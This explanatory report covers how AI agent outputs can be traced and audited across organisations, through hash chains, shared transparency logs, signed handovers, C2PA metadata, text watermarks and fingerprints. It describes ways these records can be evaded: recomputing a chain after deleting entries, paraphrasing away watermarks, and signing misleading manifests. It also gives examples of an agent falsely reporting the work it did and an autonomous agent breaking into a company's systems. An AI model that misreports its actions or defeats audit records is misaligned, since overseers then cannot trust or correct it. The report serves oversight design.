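Finding out whether summary D would have been different without report A usually takes a rerun, however detailed the logs are. Wang and colleagues therefore advise organisations that want auditable agents to keep their logs at the level of steps and spend money on ways to rerun the agents rather than on more detailed logging. The manufacturer could run the second agent again with 79 per cent in the report and see whether it still recommends the supplier. Because agents can respond differently to the same input, the manufacturer would have to run it many times with each figure and compare the results.

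Zhao cautions that an observed link between steps in an agent's run shows shared access to something, "not proven reliance". He recovered links from the logs of six collections of agent runs and used four summary measures of them to predict which runs would fail. He then made altered graphs in which each step had the same number of links, but to different earlier steps. The real links did not predict failure reliably better than the altered ones in any of the six collections. The test could have missed a real difference, because two of the four measures were the same for both graphs by design. Still, the results suggest that a graph can look informative merely because of its shape.

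### Computing shares of responsibility

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) want to go further. In *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, they propose using such records to calculate how much responsibility each party bears for a harm. They begin with each party's causal contribution:

contribution = (chance of the harm, given what happened) − (chance of the harm if the party's decisions were removed)

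Suppose the manufacturer had an 80 per cent chance of signing the bad contract with the wrong figure in the report, and a 50 per cent chance without it. The contribution of the purchasing department, which ran the agent, would be the difference, 0.3. Under the proposal, a party's share is proportional to its contribution if it could reasonably have foreseen the harm, and zero otherwise. The remainder goes to the institutions that could have prevented the harm through standards or monitoring, so that the shares add up to 1.

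This resembles Thompson's tests for public officials, which also cover contribution and ignorance, although the formula has no term for acting under compulsion. The formula's main strength is that a party can't escape responsibility just because the system was complicated. It also bases foreseeability on what a reasonably informed person in that role should have expected, so a company gains nothing by staying ignorant.

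But the numbers are much less reliable than they look. Hu and colleagues call the causal contribution a "theoretical anchor", which nobody observes directly. Even with perfect figures, the formula sets only the ratio between the parties' shares, not their size. If the purchasing department contributed 0.3 and a careless manager 0.1, their shares must be in the ratio of three to one, but they could be 75 and 25 per cent, or 60 and 20 with the remaining 20 for the institution.

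It also goes wrong when an error arrives by two routes. Suppose a director read the wrong figure in both the board paper and the email, and either alone would have convinced her to approve the deal. She would still have approved it if one had been missing, so the manager and the author of the email would each have a contribution of zero, even if both should have checked the figure.

In its experiments, the group trained software to predict from the early steps of an agent's run whether the run would fail. The software did much better than chance on four benchmarks. In one web-browsing test, it flagged a badly aimed search query as a warning sign, with a risk score of 0.51. The researchers attribute the query to the developer of the agent's search skill, who in their view had failed to set limits. They made that judgement themselves, since the software supplied only the risk score. A warning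 sign also need not be a cause, because an agent may search badly when the run has already gone wrong.

Hu and colleagues accept that people must decide how much weight to give law, ethics and other considerations, and they argue that a formula brings disagreements about this into the open. That is fair, but a disciplinary panel or court that sees "60 per cent" may take it for a measurement. The records would be more useful as evidence on the separate questions of what each person did and what they could have known.

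A record of data flow is also more useful for ruling out causes than for proving them. If the graph is complete and no path leads from report A to a decision, the report did not influence that decision through the recorded systems. Sometimes dates alone can rule out a cause. The October document in Birmingham, for example, arrived too late to have caused the original ban.

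## How can custody be recorded when an output passes between organisations?

A lineage graph covers only the systems that send it data. If the manufacturer emails supplier report A to another company, the manufacturer's mail server records that it was sent, but whatever the recipient does next lies beyond the manufacturer's accountability horizon. The recipient has the report but not the log of the agent that wrote it. A handover record can give both companies the same facts, as long as neither can later change it without the other noticing.

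### What a handover record holds

Suppose the manufacturer sends the report to a contractor that assembles its pumps and needs to choose a valve supplier. An invented record of that handover might look like this.

| Field | Entry for report A | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier and hash | SR-0412, version 2; hash 9f2c…e71b | Shows exactly which file changed hands |
| Producing system | Purchasing agent 3.1, with the name and version of its language model | Leads to the agent's log, and to other reports by the same version |
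| Authorised by | Head of purchasing, request of 2 March 2026 | Names someone who can answer for the work |
| Recipient | The contractor's planning department | Names someone to warn if the report is wrong |
| Stated purpose | Shortlist of valve suppliers | Shows whether a later use went further than intended |
| Human review | A buyer read the summary; nobody checked the delivery figures | Tells the recipient what still needs checking |
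| Time | 9 March 2026, 14:05 UTC | Puts the handover in order with other events |
| Replaces | Version 1, with its hash | Tells holders of version 1 that it is out of date |

The recipient field is the most useful for forward tracing. When somebody finds that the report's figure of 97 per cent should be 79, the manufacturer can use the report's identifier to find every handover record and write to each recipient.

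The review field needs more than a yes or no. *An Agent Action Capsule Profile for SCITT* (Mih, 2026) proposes a format for recording a single agent action, built on SCITT, a standard for shared logs. In this format, a record can list a human as the decision-maker only if it also gives the approver as "human". The rule is meant to stop companies from presenting an automatic approval as human oversight. It catches careless records, but a company can still lie by filling in both fields. Even an honest "yes" doesn't show whether the buyer checked the figures or only glanced at the layout.

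A record can easily name the producing system and the authoriser, but those entries are hard to verify. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures showing that only 22 per cent of organisations give agents their own identities, while 46 per cent run them on shared keys. If ten agents share a key, a log may show that one of them wrote the report but not which one. The paper also reports no standard in use for checking authority that passes through several agents. If the purchasing agent had a second agent collect the delivery figures, the contractor would have no standard way to verify that the head of purchasing's permission covered the second agent.

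A record can also point to a separate approval, such as a signed permit for the job. Rampalli (2026), in *Binding Per-Action Authorization and Memory Provenance into Agent Action Capsules*, adds such pointers to Mih's format but warns that a pointer doesn't prove the work was approved. Someone still has to open the approval and check that it covers this piece of work.

### Linking the records in a chain

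A plain file of handover records is easy to edit. Once the wrong figure causes trouble, someone at the manufacturer might change "nobody checked the delivery figures" to "figures checked". A hash chain makes this kind of change visible, because each entry includes the hash of the one before:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), r(i))

Here r(i) is the i-th record, H is the hash function, and h(i) is the code stored with the record. The first record uses an agreed starting value in place of h(i−1).

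If somebody edits the second record in a chain of five, anyone who recomputes the codes will get a different h(2). Each code is used to compute the next, so h(3), h(4) and h(5) will differ too. To hide the edit, the person who made it has to recompute all four codes, which takes a computer a fraction of a second. A hash chain held by only one party therefore gives little protection against that party.

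Halo-record, an open-source package by Brian Kuan, runs inside an AI agent and writes one line for each tool call, model call, data access or approval (Zorz, *Halo-record*, 2026). Each line includes the hash of the previous line. The package stores hashes and redacted summaries instead of the raw data, and anyone can check the chain without a key or the vendor's permission. But an operator could delete a day's records, recompute the rest of the chain, and produce a file that passes every check.

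Zorz's remedy is a witness, an outsider who regularly notes the number of records and the latest hash. If the witness has noted five records and h(5), the manufacturer can't edit the second record without changing h(5) or drop the fifth without changing the count. Records made since the witness's last visit don't have this protection, so daily visits leave up to a day for tampering. A record that was never written changes neither the count nor the hash, so the witness can't detect the omission.

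Kuan told Zorz that adoption was at an early stage, with mostly engineers and security researchers trying the package out. He plans to fund the work by running a witness service. As a reason for automatic recording, he cited a July 2026 incident in which an autonomous agent broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and took about 17,600 actions in five days. The company found it impractical to reconstruct the actions by hand and could retrieve only some of the agent's logs.

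Halo-record runs inside the agent's own software, which is a weakness if the agent or an intruder can switch it off. It also covers only one side of a handover. It could show that the manufacturer's agent sent report A, but the contractor would need its own records to show what happened next.

### Signatures from both sides

Signatures make it harder for either company to misrepresent a handover later. When a manufacturer passes an AI-generated output to a contractor, the manufacturer signs the handover record, and the contractor signs an acknowledgement that contains the record's hash. If the manufacturer later changes the record's entry on human review, the contractor can produce the signed original. The contractor can't deny having received the record, because it signed the acknowledgement.

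*Bilateral Attestation of Cross-Organization Agent Actions* (Mih, 2026) describes an exchange for cases where one company's agent asks another's to do something, such as fill an order. The requesting company signs the request and its terms. The other company checks who is asking and tests the request against its own rules, then signs a statement of what it did, including any refusal. Finally, each company acknowledges the other's statement. The acknowledgement confirms only receipt, so a company that disagrees has to make a separate record linked to the first.

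The design also covers exchanges that stop halfway. The requesting company can record that it could not confirm delivery, that the other side received the request but did not sign in time, or that the other side refused to sign. In the case of report A, a contractor would have a good excuse for using the old figure if it never received the correction, but not if it received the correction and refused to sign for it.

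The July 2026 version of Mih's draft left the data formats for later, so two companies could not have built compatible software from it alone. Signatures also don't stop the manufacturer and the contractor from colluding. They could destroy the old records and sign a backdated set, and an outsider such as a regulator would have no way to tell.

### A shared log that issues receipts

An outsider can check the records if both companies register them in a log that neither controls. In June 2026 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, published a standard design for such logs. It comes from a working group called Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust, or SCITT. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, compare registration to a visit to a notary. For report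 A, it would work as follows:

1. The manufacturer writes a statement about the report, in this case the handover record, and signs it.
2. It submits the statement to a "transparency service", which checks the signature and applies its own published rules.
3. The service adds the statement to a log that can only grow, and returns a signed receipt.
4. The contractor checks the receipt with the service's public key. It can do this without contacting the service.

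The receipt has to show that a statement is in the log without reproducing the whole log. In the standard's worked example, the log has eight statements. The service hashes each one, then builds a tree by hashing the results in pairs, which gives four hashes, then two, then one. The service signs the last hash, which depends on all eight statements. A receipt for one statement includes three other hashes, one from each level of pairing. The contractor's software starts with the hash of its own statement, combines it with those three in turn, and should get the hash that the service signed. Receipts stay short as the log grows, since a receipt from a log of a million statements needs only about 20 hashes.

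A dishonest service might show one version of the log to the manufacturer and another to a regulator. The standard forbids this, and auditors who compare their receipts and copies of the log can detect it. Certificate Transparency set a precedent for this approach with public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. SCITT extends the approach to statements about any product.

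A company may not want strangers to read its handover records in the log, so the standard also allows it to register only a hash. A hash protects a long report well, but a short entry can be guessed. If the manufacturer registered the hash of "97 per cent" by itself, anyone could hash every percentage from 0 to 100 and see which one matched. Mih therefore wants user names and account numbers kept out of his records, even as hashes, because nobody can remove them afterwards.

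Nobody can correct an entry in place either. The manufacturer would register a new statement about the same report, and anyone who searched the log would find both. But the standard described by Birkholz and colleagues does not cover how the parties learn about changes. A contractor that checked its receipt in March will not learn about a correction made in May unless it checks again or someone tells it.

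### Who should write the record?

Shared logs can preserve whatever people submit, so it matters who makes the record. The easiest source is the agent, which can describe its own work at the end of a job. Suppose the purchasing agent reports that it "reviewed three years of delivery data", but the file system shows that it opened one web page. Both records may end up in a hash chain, but only the file system recorded the agent's actions as they happened.

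Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, assume that nobody should have to trust the agent. In their main example, a user asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket they can't cancel. To claim a refund, the user has to know which of the three agents went wrong, but three separate private logs may not show this.

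Their answer is for every participant to record its own part under a shared identifier. The draft proposes four types of record:

- **Interaction records** cover prompts, responses, approvals and refusals.
- **Action records** cover what happened at the point where an action took effect, such as a booking.
- **Delegation records** show who passed which powers to whom, and with what limits.
- **Authorisation transition records** show when permissions changed and what triggered the change.

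Each record also points to an earlier one, so an auditor can work back from the ticket to the original request. The airline's system records the request as it arrived, regardless of what the agent claims to have sent. A separate service stores the records, because an agent that records itself "cannot, by itself, deliver non-repudiation to a third party". An outsider relying on such an agent's records would have no protection if the agent or its operator later denied what happened.

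The design also allows for attestation, in which a computer supplies signed evidence of the software and configuration it was running when it made a record. For report A, this could let the contractor check the label "purchasing agent 3.1" instead of relying on what the manufacturer typed in.

The main limitation of these records for tracing outputs is that they follow requests, permissions and actions, while a document can keep moving long after the last action in the job. If an agent emails report A to the contractor, an action record will show the email. But when a planner at the contractor forwards the report to a customer by hand a month later, there is no agent action to record, so the two companies would still need handover records for the report itself.

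Most of this work is at an early stage. Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, and drafts expire after six months unless someone renews them.

| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Birkholz and colleagues | Shared logs and receipts | Published as RFC 9943, June 2026; a "Proposed Standard", which is an approved standard despite the name |
| Kühlewind and Birkholz | Auditing agents across organisations | Individual draft, September 2026 |
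| Mih | Format for recording one agent action | Individual draft, November 2026 |
| Mih | Signed exchanges between two organisations | Individual draft, July 2026, with later revisions |
| Rampalli | Links from an action to its approval | Individual draft, July 2026 |

In November 2026, the IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* page listed 39 related documents outside the working group's own programme. Fifteen had "agent" in the title, though one of these was a notice that its author had given up. Interest is clearly high, but with so many competing formats, the manufacturer and the contractor could end up with records that neither can read. An attempt to bring the work together stalled on 6 July, when the request for an IETF session on auditing agents in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) was turned down.

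Mih's format is further along in that software for checking it exists in four programming languages, though all are early releases. His company wrote the format and the software and also runs the accompanying public log. A company in a serious dispute would probably also want a log run by somebody else, which the SCITT standard allows.

### True entries and missing entries

With signatures, a hash chain and a shared log, the contractor can establish who made a record, that it existed by a certain time, and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the record is true. Birkholz and colleagues write that "registering a Statement only proves it was produced by an Issuer". If a buyer falsely wrote "all figures checked" on the handover record, the log would preserve that claim unchanged.

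A record made in good faith can also be wrong. In Mih's action format, "confirmed" means that the recording system received a response, such as a message from the contractor's server that the report had arrived. An attacker could have forged that message, and even a genuine message would not show that anyone had opened the report.

The manufacturer chooses the time it writes on the handover record, while the log adds the time of registration. If a record dated 9 March reached the log in June, after the valves started to arrive late, it deserves suspicion. But the delay doesn't prove fraud, because the standard doesn't require companies to register statements promptly or in order.

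Missing entries are the more serious problem for forward tracing, since a search can't follow a handover that nobody recorded. The standard lets companies register some statements and withhold others. Birkholz and colleagues make the recipient responsible for rejecting any signed statement that lacks a receipt from a trusted log. This could work well between companies that exchange reports under a contract. If the contractor refuses reports without receipts, the manufacturer has a strong reason to register every one it sends. The policy doesn't help when a planner copies two paragraphs of the report into a chat with a customer, since neither person thinks of that as a handover.

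Kühlewind and Birkholz also acknowledge that their design doesn't solve the problem of a hostile service that refuses to record what happened, or of operators who all collude. Independent records make lying harder, because several parties have to tell the same lie, but they help only where at least one party is honest and kept a record.

### One step back and one step forward

A shared log is one way to connect the records of many companies, but European food law uses a simpler method. Article 18 of Regulation 178/2002, the EU's general food law, requires a food business to be able to identify who supplied it with any food or ingredient, and which other businesses it supplied with its products. People in the industry call this "one step back, one step forward". The business must give this information to the authorities when they ask.

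Suppose inspectors find a contaminated jar of sauce in a supermarket. The supermarket names the factory, the factory names the spice importer, and the importer names every other business that bought the spice. The inspectors can reconstruct the whole chain, even though each business only has to know its own suppliers and customers. Companies can keep their trading partners secret from competitors, and nobody has to build or pay for a central database.

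The same rule would suit AI outputs, because it requires organisations to keep track only of those they deal with directly. The manufacturer would record that it sent report A to the contractor. The contractor would record where the report came from and which of its own customers received it or anything based on it. Food inspectors can legally demand food companies' records. Two companies that exchange reports could write a similar duty into their contract, but it would bind only them unless they included the same terms in their contracts with others.

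Reports are harder to trace than food in two ways. First, a stock count may reveal that a factory shipped a pallet of sauce without recording it, but copying a report leaves the original in place. Second, recipients mix reports with other material. Article 18 doesn't explicitly require businesses to record which delivery of spice went into which jar. A contractor that keeps only the equivalent records could list its suppliers and customers without knowing which of its own documents used the 97 per cent figure. It would need a lineage graph inside its own systems to link the reports it received to the documents it sent out.

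The larger weakness is that the chain depends on every company in it. Suppose, for illustration, that a report passes through five handovers, and each handover's record has a 90 per cent chance of surviving, independently of the others. The chance that all five records survive is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. If each record has only a 70 per cent chance, that falls to 17 per cent. For a 90 per cent chance of following the report all the way, each record would need about a 98 per cent chance of surviving.

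The one-step rule produces two records of each handover, one kept by the sender and one by the recipient, but an investigator working forward can't easily use the recipient's. If the manufacturer has lost its record of sending the report, it doesn't know to ask the contractor. A shared log searchable by the report's identifier would fix this, because either company's entry would reveal the handover. In the same illustration, if each company keeps its record 90 per cent of the time, at least one of the two records would survive 99 per cent of the time, and the chance of following all five handovers would rise from 59 to 95 per cent. If each company keeps its record 70 per cent of the time, that chance would rise from 17 to 62 per cent. The real gain would probably be smaller, because the two companies' failures are unlikely to be independent. For example, when someone reads a figure out over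 the phone, both companies may fail to record it.

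## How can an output be recognised once it is separated from its records?

A copied passage may turn up again later, whereas a phone call leaves nothing to find. For example, the contractor's planner might paste two paragraphs of supplier report A into a chat with a customer, and neither company might record it. If the customer wants to know a month later where the text came from, they have only the words to go on, because the text has no file name, identifier or handover record.

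Four methods can connect a stray copy with its origin, and they differ in what defeats them and who can use them.

| Method | How it works | What defeats it | Who can check | What a match reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attached metadata (Content Credentials) | The file contains a signed note about its origin | Screenshots, file conversion, copying out the text | Anyone with suitable software | Whatever the signer stated |
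| Watermark | The words or pixels contain a hidden pattern | Rewriting, or too short an extract | Whoever has the key or access to a detector | Often only which company's AI was involved |
| Fingerprint | Software compares a condensed description of the copy with a store of earlier ones | Heavy rewriting, or a gap in the store | Whoever can search the store | The original item, if the store links to it |
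| Log matching | Software searches a full log of what the AI system wrote | Heavy rewriting, or deletion of the log | Whoever holds the log | Possibly the account, the time and the request |

### Metadata attached to the file

Content Credentials follow an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. The signed note, which the standard calls a manifest, can record the tool that made a file, the time, and other details of its history (OpenAI, *C2PA in ChatGPT Images*). The manifest normally includes a hash of the file (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026, *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*). If someone converts or recompresses an image, the hash no longer matches, even though the image looks the same. C2PA therefore also allows a looser link, in which a watermark or fingerprint connects the image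 to its manifest.

People often remove the metadata without meaning to. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists format conversion, re-saving and screenshots among the causes. Pasted text always loses it, because the credential stays in the original file. The customer in the example would therefore find no credential, even if the manufacturer had signed report A.

Signed metadata is useful because anyone can read it without asking the company that made the file, but many of the largest websites read it badly or not at all. Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on five platforms that had promised to label such content. IPTC, a news-industry standards body that dates the audit to March 2026, examined why the labels were missing. Some AI tools use C2PA, while Meta's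 uses an older tag that IPTC designed.

| Platform | Share of AI content labelled | What IPTC concluded |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Reads C2PA but not IPTC's tag |
| Pinterest | 67% | Reads both, but not Google's more complex version of C2PA |
| YouTube | About half | Labelled everything from OpenAI, but does not read IPTC's tag |
| TikTok | About a third | Does not read IPTC's tag |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images (14%) | Seems to read IPTC's tag but not C2PA |

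LinkedIn labelled everything from Google and OpenAI and nothing from Meta, so its failures came from mismatched formats, not lost metadata. That should be fairly easy to fix, and every platform except Instagram had improved since Indicator's first audit the previous October. But this was one journalist's sample, and the test was easy because the files were fresh, came from well-known tools, and nobody had tried to hide their origin. Platforms would probably label fewer files that had passed through several hands.

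### How a text watermark works

A watermark is part of the content, so it can survive copying and pasting. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues published the basic method for text in 2023, in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. A language model writes in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. Before it chooses each one, the software uses a secret key and the preceding text to pick out part of the model's vocabulary as a favoured list. It then makes the model slightly more likely to choose from that list. Readers notice nothing, but anyone with the key can recreate the lists and count how often the text follows them:

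z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

T is the number of word pieces in the text, g is the number that came from the favoured list, and γ is the share expected to come from that list by chance. z measures how many standard deviations g is above the number expected by chance.

When each favoured list holds half the vocabulary, an unmarked passage of 200 word pieces would contain about 100 favoured pieces by chance. If the checker counts 130, z is 30 divided by the square root of 50, or 4.2. Only about one unmarked passage in 90,000 would score that high.

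If the same passage is put into a board paper with 800 of the manager's own word pieces, about 400 of those will be on the favoured lists by chance, bringing the total to 530 out of 1,000. The excess is still 30, but the normal variation is larger, so z for the whole paper is only 1.9. About one unmarked document in 35 would score at least that high. A company that scanned thousands of its documents would get too many false alarms to act on such a score.

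Testing the paper in blocks of 200 recovers some of the signal. If one block coincides with the pasted passage, its z is 4.2 again, but if the passage is split evenly between two blocks, each scores only 2.1. Overlapping blocks avoid this problem but require many more tests, and each test is another chance of a false alarm. Even with five separate blocks and a 1 per cent false alarm rate for each, an unmarked paper has a 4.9 per cent chance of raising at least one false alarm. A stricter threshold lowers that chance but misses more weakly marked passages.

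Watermarks can't be reliably detected in short extracts. The phrase "97 per cent" might be four word pieces long. If all four came from the favoured lists, z would be 2, but one in 16 unmarked phrases of that length would score the same by chance. A watermark therefore can't be used to trace the wrong figure when it is copied on its own, even though the figure is the part of report A that causes the harm.

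### The watermark in Claude's text

Text watermarks came into wide use in 2026. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes the watermark in Claude models, which is based on Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. A language model normally uses a random number to choose between words that would fit about equally well, such as "overcast" and "grey". Claude's software instead makes that choice using a key and the preceding few words. Over many sentences, each word appears as often as it would without the watermark, but someone with the key can check whether the word choices match it.

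The mark is strongest where the model had many choices. A sentence with only one correct ending can't carry the mark, and neither can most code, so finding AI-written code usually depends on other clues. Report A would probably carry a clear mark in its general comments on the suppliers and hardly any in its table of delivery rates.

A match means that Claude was probably involved at some point. Anthropic cautions that someone may have used Claude only to translate or summarise a text whose ideas came from elsewhere. The mark contains nothing that identifies the user, the organisation or the conversation, which protects users' privacy but severely limits tracing. If the manufacturer and its main competitor both use Claude, their reports carry the same kind of mark, and a detector can't show which company a stray paragraph came from.

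The customer in the example probably couldn't run the test anyway. Anthropic offers its text detector in a private preview to regulators, police, journalists, researchers and some other groups, including some companies that must check marks on their own Claude outputs. Anyone can use the tool that reads Claude's Content Credentials in files for free.

### What paraphrasing does to the mark

Light editing leaves enough of the original words for a detector to find the watermark. Paraphrasing replaces many of them and also changes the earlier words that determined how the remaining ones were chosen. *Watermarks for Embeddings-as-a-Service Large Language Models* (2025) describes the resulting trade-off for designers. Making each word choice depend on a longer run of earlier words improves the quality of the text, but it also makes the watermark more fragile, because changing any word in the run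 can break it.

Paraphrasing can make a watermark much harder to detect. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) tested a watermark on two open models, OLMoE and one from DeepSeek, and had a third model paraphrase the marked texts. The paraphrases mostly kept the meaning, but the detector caught only 34.9 per cent of the texts from OLMoE and 57 per cent of those from DeepSeek. It flagged at most 1.1 per cent of paraphrased texts without a watermark, so a positive result was still some evidence that a text had been marked, but a negative result was very little evidence that it hadn't.

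Better designs may narrow the gap. *OpenStamp* (2026) describes a watermark that depends more on the meaning of the preceding text than on its exact words. After paraphrasing, this watermark was easier to detect than the rival watermarks on both models tested. Neither experiment covers Claude's watermark, and Anthropic publishes no detection rate for paraphrased text, though it acknowledges that a complete rewrite removes the watermark.

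In an office, another AI system often does the rewriting. When the second agent turns report A into summary D, it chooses nearly all the words itself. If its model also has a watermark, D will carry a clear mark from that model. The mark identifies the system that last chose the words, which may not be the source of the wrong delivery rate.

### Fingerprints and logs

A fingerprint is like a hash, except that similar content produces similar fingerprints. One simple method for images shrinks the image to a grid of 64 squares and records whether each is lighter or darker than average. Recompressing the image changes few of the 64 values.

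Software can divide a text into overlapping runs of five words and store a short code for each run. A sentence of 20 words has 16 such runs. If an editor changes one word in the middle, five runs no longer match, but the other 11 are usually enough to recognise the sentence, whereas a thorough paraphrase may leave no matching runs.

Fingerprinting needs only these condensed descriptions. Logging instead records each instance in which the system generates content, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026). If the log keeps the full text, software can search it by meaning as well as by wording, much as Lenovo's system did to link sentences to their sources. Krishna, Song and colleagues tested this in *Paraphrasing Evades Detectors of AI-Generated Text, but Retrieval Is an Effective Defense* (2023). They searched a store of 15 million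 generated texts and recognised 80 to 97 per cent of the paraphrased versions, while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of human writing.

Those rates are much better than the ones in *WoE Wrote It?*, although the two experiments used different models and paraphrasers. The results are also several years old, and a large provider's log would hold far more than 15 million texts. Many users ask similar questions and get similar answers, so a search by meaning would find more coincidental matches as the log grew.

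A store or log is useful for tracing mainly because a match can identify one particular output. If the manufacturer kept fingerprints of everything its agents wrote, the customer could send in the two pasted paragraphs and learn that they came from version 2 of report SR-0412. The handover record for that version would show that the contractor received it. A watermark that identifies only the model can't link the paragraphs to that record.

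But the customer has to know whom to ask and be willing to send a possibly confidential text. A match also shows only that two passages are alike. The purchasing agent may have copied a sentence from the supplier's brochure, and the customer may have the same brochure. The manufacturer would need to compare dates and look for other matching sentences before concluding that the text came from its report.

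A provider also cannot search for an output it never recorded. When a company runs an openly available model on its own computers, the model's developer has no log of the output, so the company needs to keep its own.

### When the metadata and the watermark disagree

Using two methods together should help, because a copy that loses one mark may keep the other. OpenAI puts both C2PA metadata and a SynthID watermark in images from ChatGPT for this reason. But the two marks can contradict each other.

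Nemecek and colleagues made 500 AI images and added an invisible watermark to each. They then signed two copies of each image, which differed only in the manifest. The honest manifest listed an AI model as the image's creator. The misleading one listed only an edit in a photo program and left out the field for AI origin. C2PA allows this omission, so the group could produce a valid signature without breaking any security.

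They put one of the images through Content Credentials Verify, a public checking tool. The tool displayed the image as AI-generated when it carried the honest manifest, but as edited by a human, with no mention of AI, when it carried the misleading one. The only warning was that the tool did not recognise the group's research certificate, and a certificate from a recognised issuer would have avoided that.

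The group's remedy is to read both marks and compare them. This check flags an image if it has a valid manifest that doesn't mention AI but an AI watermark in its pixels. It sorted all 3,500 test images correctly, including 1,500 that the group had compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot before signing. At least 90 per cent of the watermark's code was still readable in every image.

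The check scored perfectly in this test but might not elsewhere, because the group controlled both the signing and the detection, used only images, and chose a very robust watermark. If an editor destroyed the watermark, only the false manifest would remain, and the comparison would find nothing wrong. The group calls the flagged images "authenticated fakes", but some contradictions are innocent. For example, a designer could brighten an AI image in ordinary editing software and export it with a credential that records only the edit. The check is best used to pick out files for closer inspection.

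The watermark in this experiment could hold 256 bits, more than enough to give every image its own number, which a provider could link to an entry in its log. Image watermarks could therefore support much more precise tracing than Claude's text mark, though the people who make the images would lose some privacy.

### How much weight can a mark bear?

Locker, Heitzenrater and Helmus, researchers at the American policy institute RAND, argued in the 2025 commentary *Overpromising on Digital Provenance and Security* that C2PA can't be a sufficient defence against misinformation by itself because its adoption is voluntary, according to a summary by Nemecek and colleagues. In *The Case for and Against AI Watermarking*, Heitzenrater (2024) urged governments to weigh the demands on computing power and infrastructure, and the effects on public trust, before relying on watermarks.

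The evidence since then mostly supports them. Indicator's audit found large gaps even among companies that had promised to cooperate. A survey by Rijsbosch and colleagues, which Nemecek's group cites, found adequate watermarking in only 38 per cent of AI image generators. Microsoft, which co-founded C2PA, also concluded that no method is reliable on its own and that combinations have limits, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft's research argues AI media authentication doesn't work reliably*.

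But the criticism applies less to a company that wants to trace its own outputs. A person who spreads a fake has a reason to remove the marks or use a tool that adds none. The manufacturer and its contractor have no such reason, and they can agree in a contract to keep credentials intact. Their problem is accidental loss, so a signed file backed by a searchable store is quite useful to them, even though it would be a weak defence against propaganda. Microsoft's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice* calls for tools that separate high-confidence signals from weaker ones. An office would also benefit from such tools, which should display a valid signature from a known partner differently from a faint watermark score.

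### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their output so that machines can recognise it. This duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems and on 2 December for those already on the market. On 10 June that year, the European Commission published a code that sets out how to comply. Companies may use another method, but must show that it is equally good. The European Commission (2026) reported that 266 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, had signed one or both parts of the code by 18 November.

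Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that most content needs at least two kinds of mark. The code's main requirements for providers are:

- **Metadata**, with a digital signature and a time stamp, in formats that can hold it.
- **A watermark** that people can't perceive. For plain text, which can't hold metadata, this is enough by itself.
- **A detector**, generally free to use, so that others can check for the provider's marks.

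Text under 200 tokens is exempt from watermarking. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) puts the limit at roughly 150 words and reports that Kalina Bontcheva, who helped lead the drafting, justified it by saying that watermarking harms quality only in very short texts. The exemption also makes statistical sense, since short texts give a detector little to count. However, many of the fragments people paste into emails and chats will have no reliable mark as a result.

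The first draft of the code required fingerprints and logs "where necessary", but the final version makes them optional. This is the most important omission for forward tracing, because these are the methods that can connect a copy to one particular output. However, caution is reasonable, since a log of everything an AI system writes would contain a lot of private material.

The metadata only has to show whether AI generated or altered the content. IPTC (2026) quotes a passage that encourages providers to add more about the content's origin, but to leave out private or commercially sensitive details unless they are strictly necessary or the user asks for them. A mark on report A could therefore satisfy the code without naming the manufacturer, the purchasing department or the report's number.

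Some of the other rules would help a mark survive. When a signatory's AI system takes in marked content and transforms it, the provider must keep the existing metadata where technically feasible. Providers must also forbid users from deliberately stripping it. By 2 February 2027, they must offer a way to find the right watermark detector without trying every company's in turn. That would help the customer in the example, who doesn't know which AI system wrote the pasted paragraphs.

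The code has separate rules requiring organisations that use AI to visibly label deepfakes and AI-generated text they publish on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. An internal supplier report needs no visible label.

### China's field for the distributor

China's mandatory labelling standard, GB 45438-2025, took effect on 1 September 2025. It requires visible labels on much AI-generated content and a hidden label in the metadata of files. The hidden label has fields for the company that produced the content and for that company's reference number. It has the same two fields for the distributor, such as a social media platform, and the accompanying rules require platforms to fill them in.

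A file downloaded from a Chinese platform can therefore show both where it was made and who passed it on. But the format has only one set of distributor fields, so it can't record a series of distributors. The label is also ordinary metadata, which a screenshot removes.

Even a complete label doesn't notify the producer when someone opens the file, forwards it or bases a decision on it. Content Credentials, watermarks and fingerprints don't either, and they help only after somebody has found a copy and decided to check it. The manufacturer could scan its own drives and the public web for passages from report A, but it has no right to search the contractor's email or the customer's chat. If it did find the two paragraphs there, it would know where they came from, but not whether the customer had read them or ordered any valves because of them.

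## What is lost when people read, edit and pass on an output?

Tracing an AI output through metadata, watermarks or fingerprints requires something to examine, such as a file or a passage of text. People often pass on an output in ways that leave much less to examine. Suppose six of the manufacturer's employees read supplier report A, and each does something different with it.

| What the employee does | What remains of report A | What could still connect it with A |
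|---|---|---|
| Pastes two paragraphs into a new document | The exact words | A fingerprint, or a watermark if the passage is long enough |
| Retypes the delivery rate | One number | A search for "97 per cent", which also finds unrelated uses |
| Summarises the report in her own words | The ideas, and perhaps the number | A comparison of meanings |
| Works a few edited sentences into his own analysis | Some phrases | A fingerprint, if enough runs of words survive |
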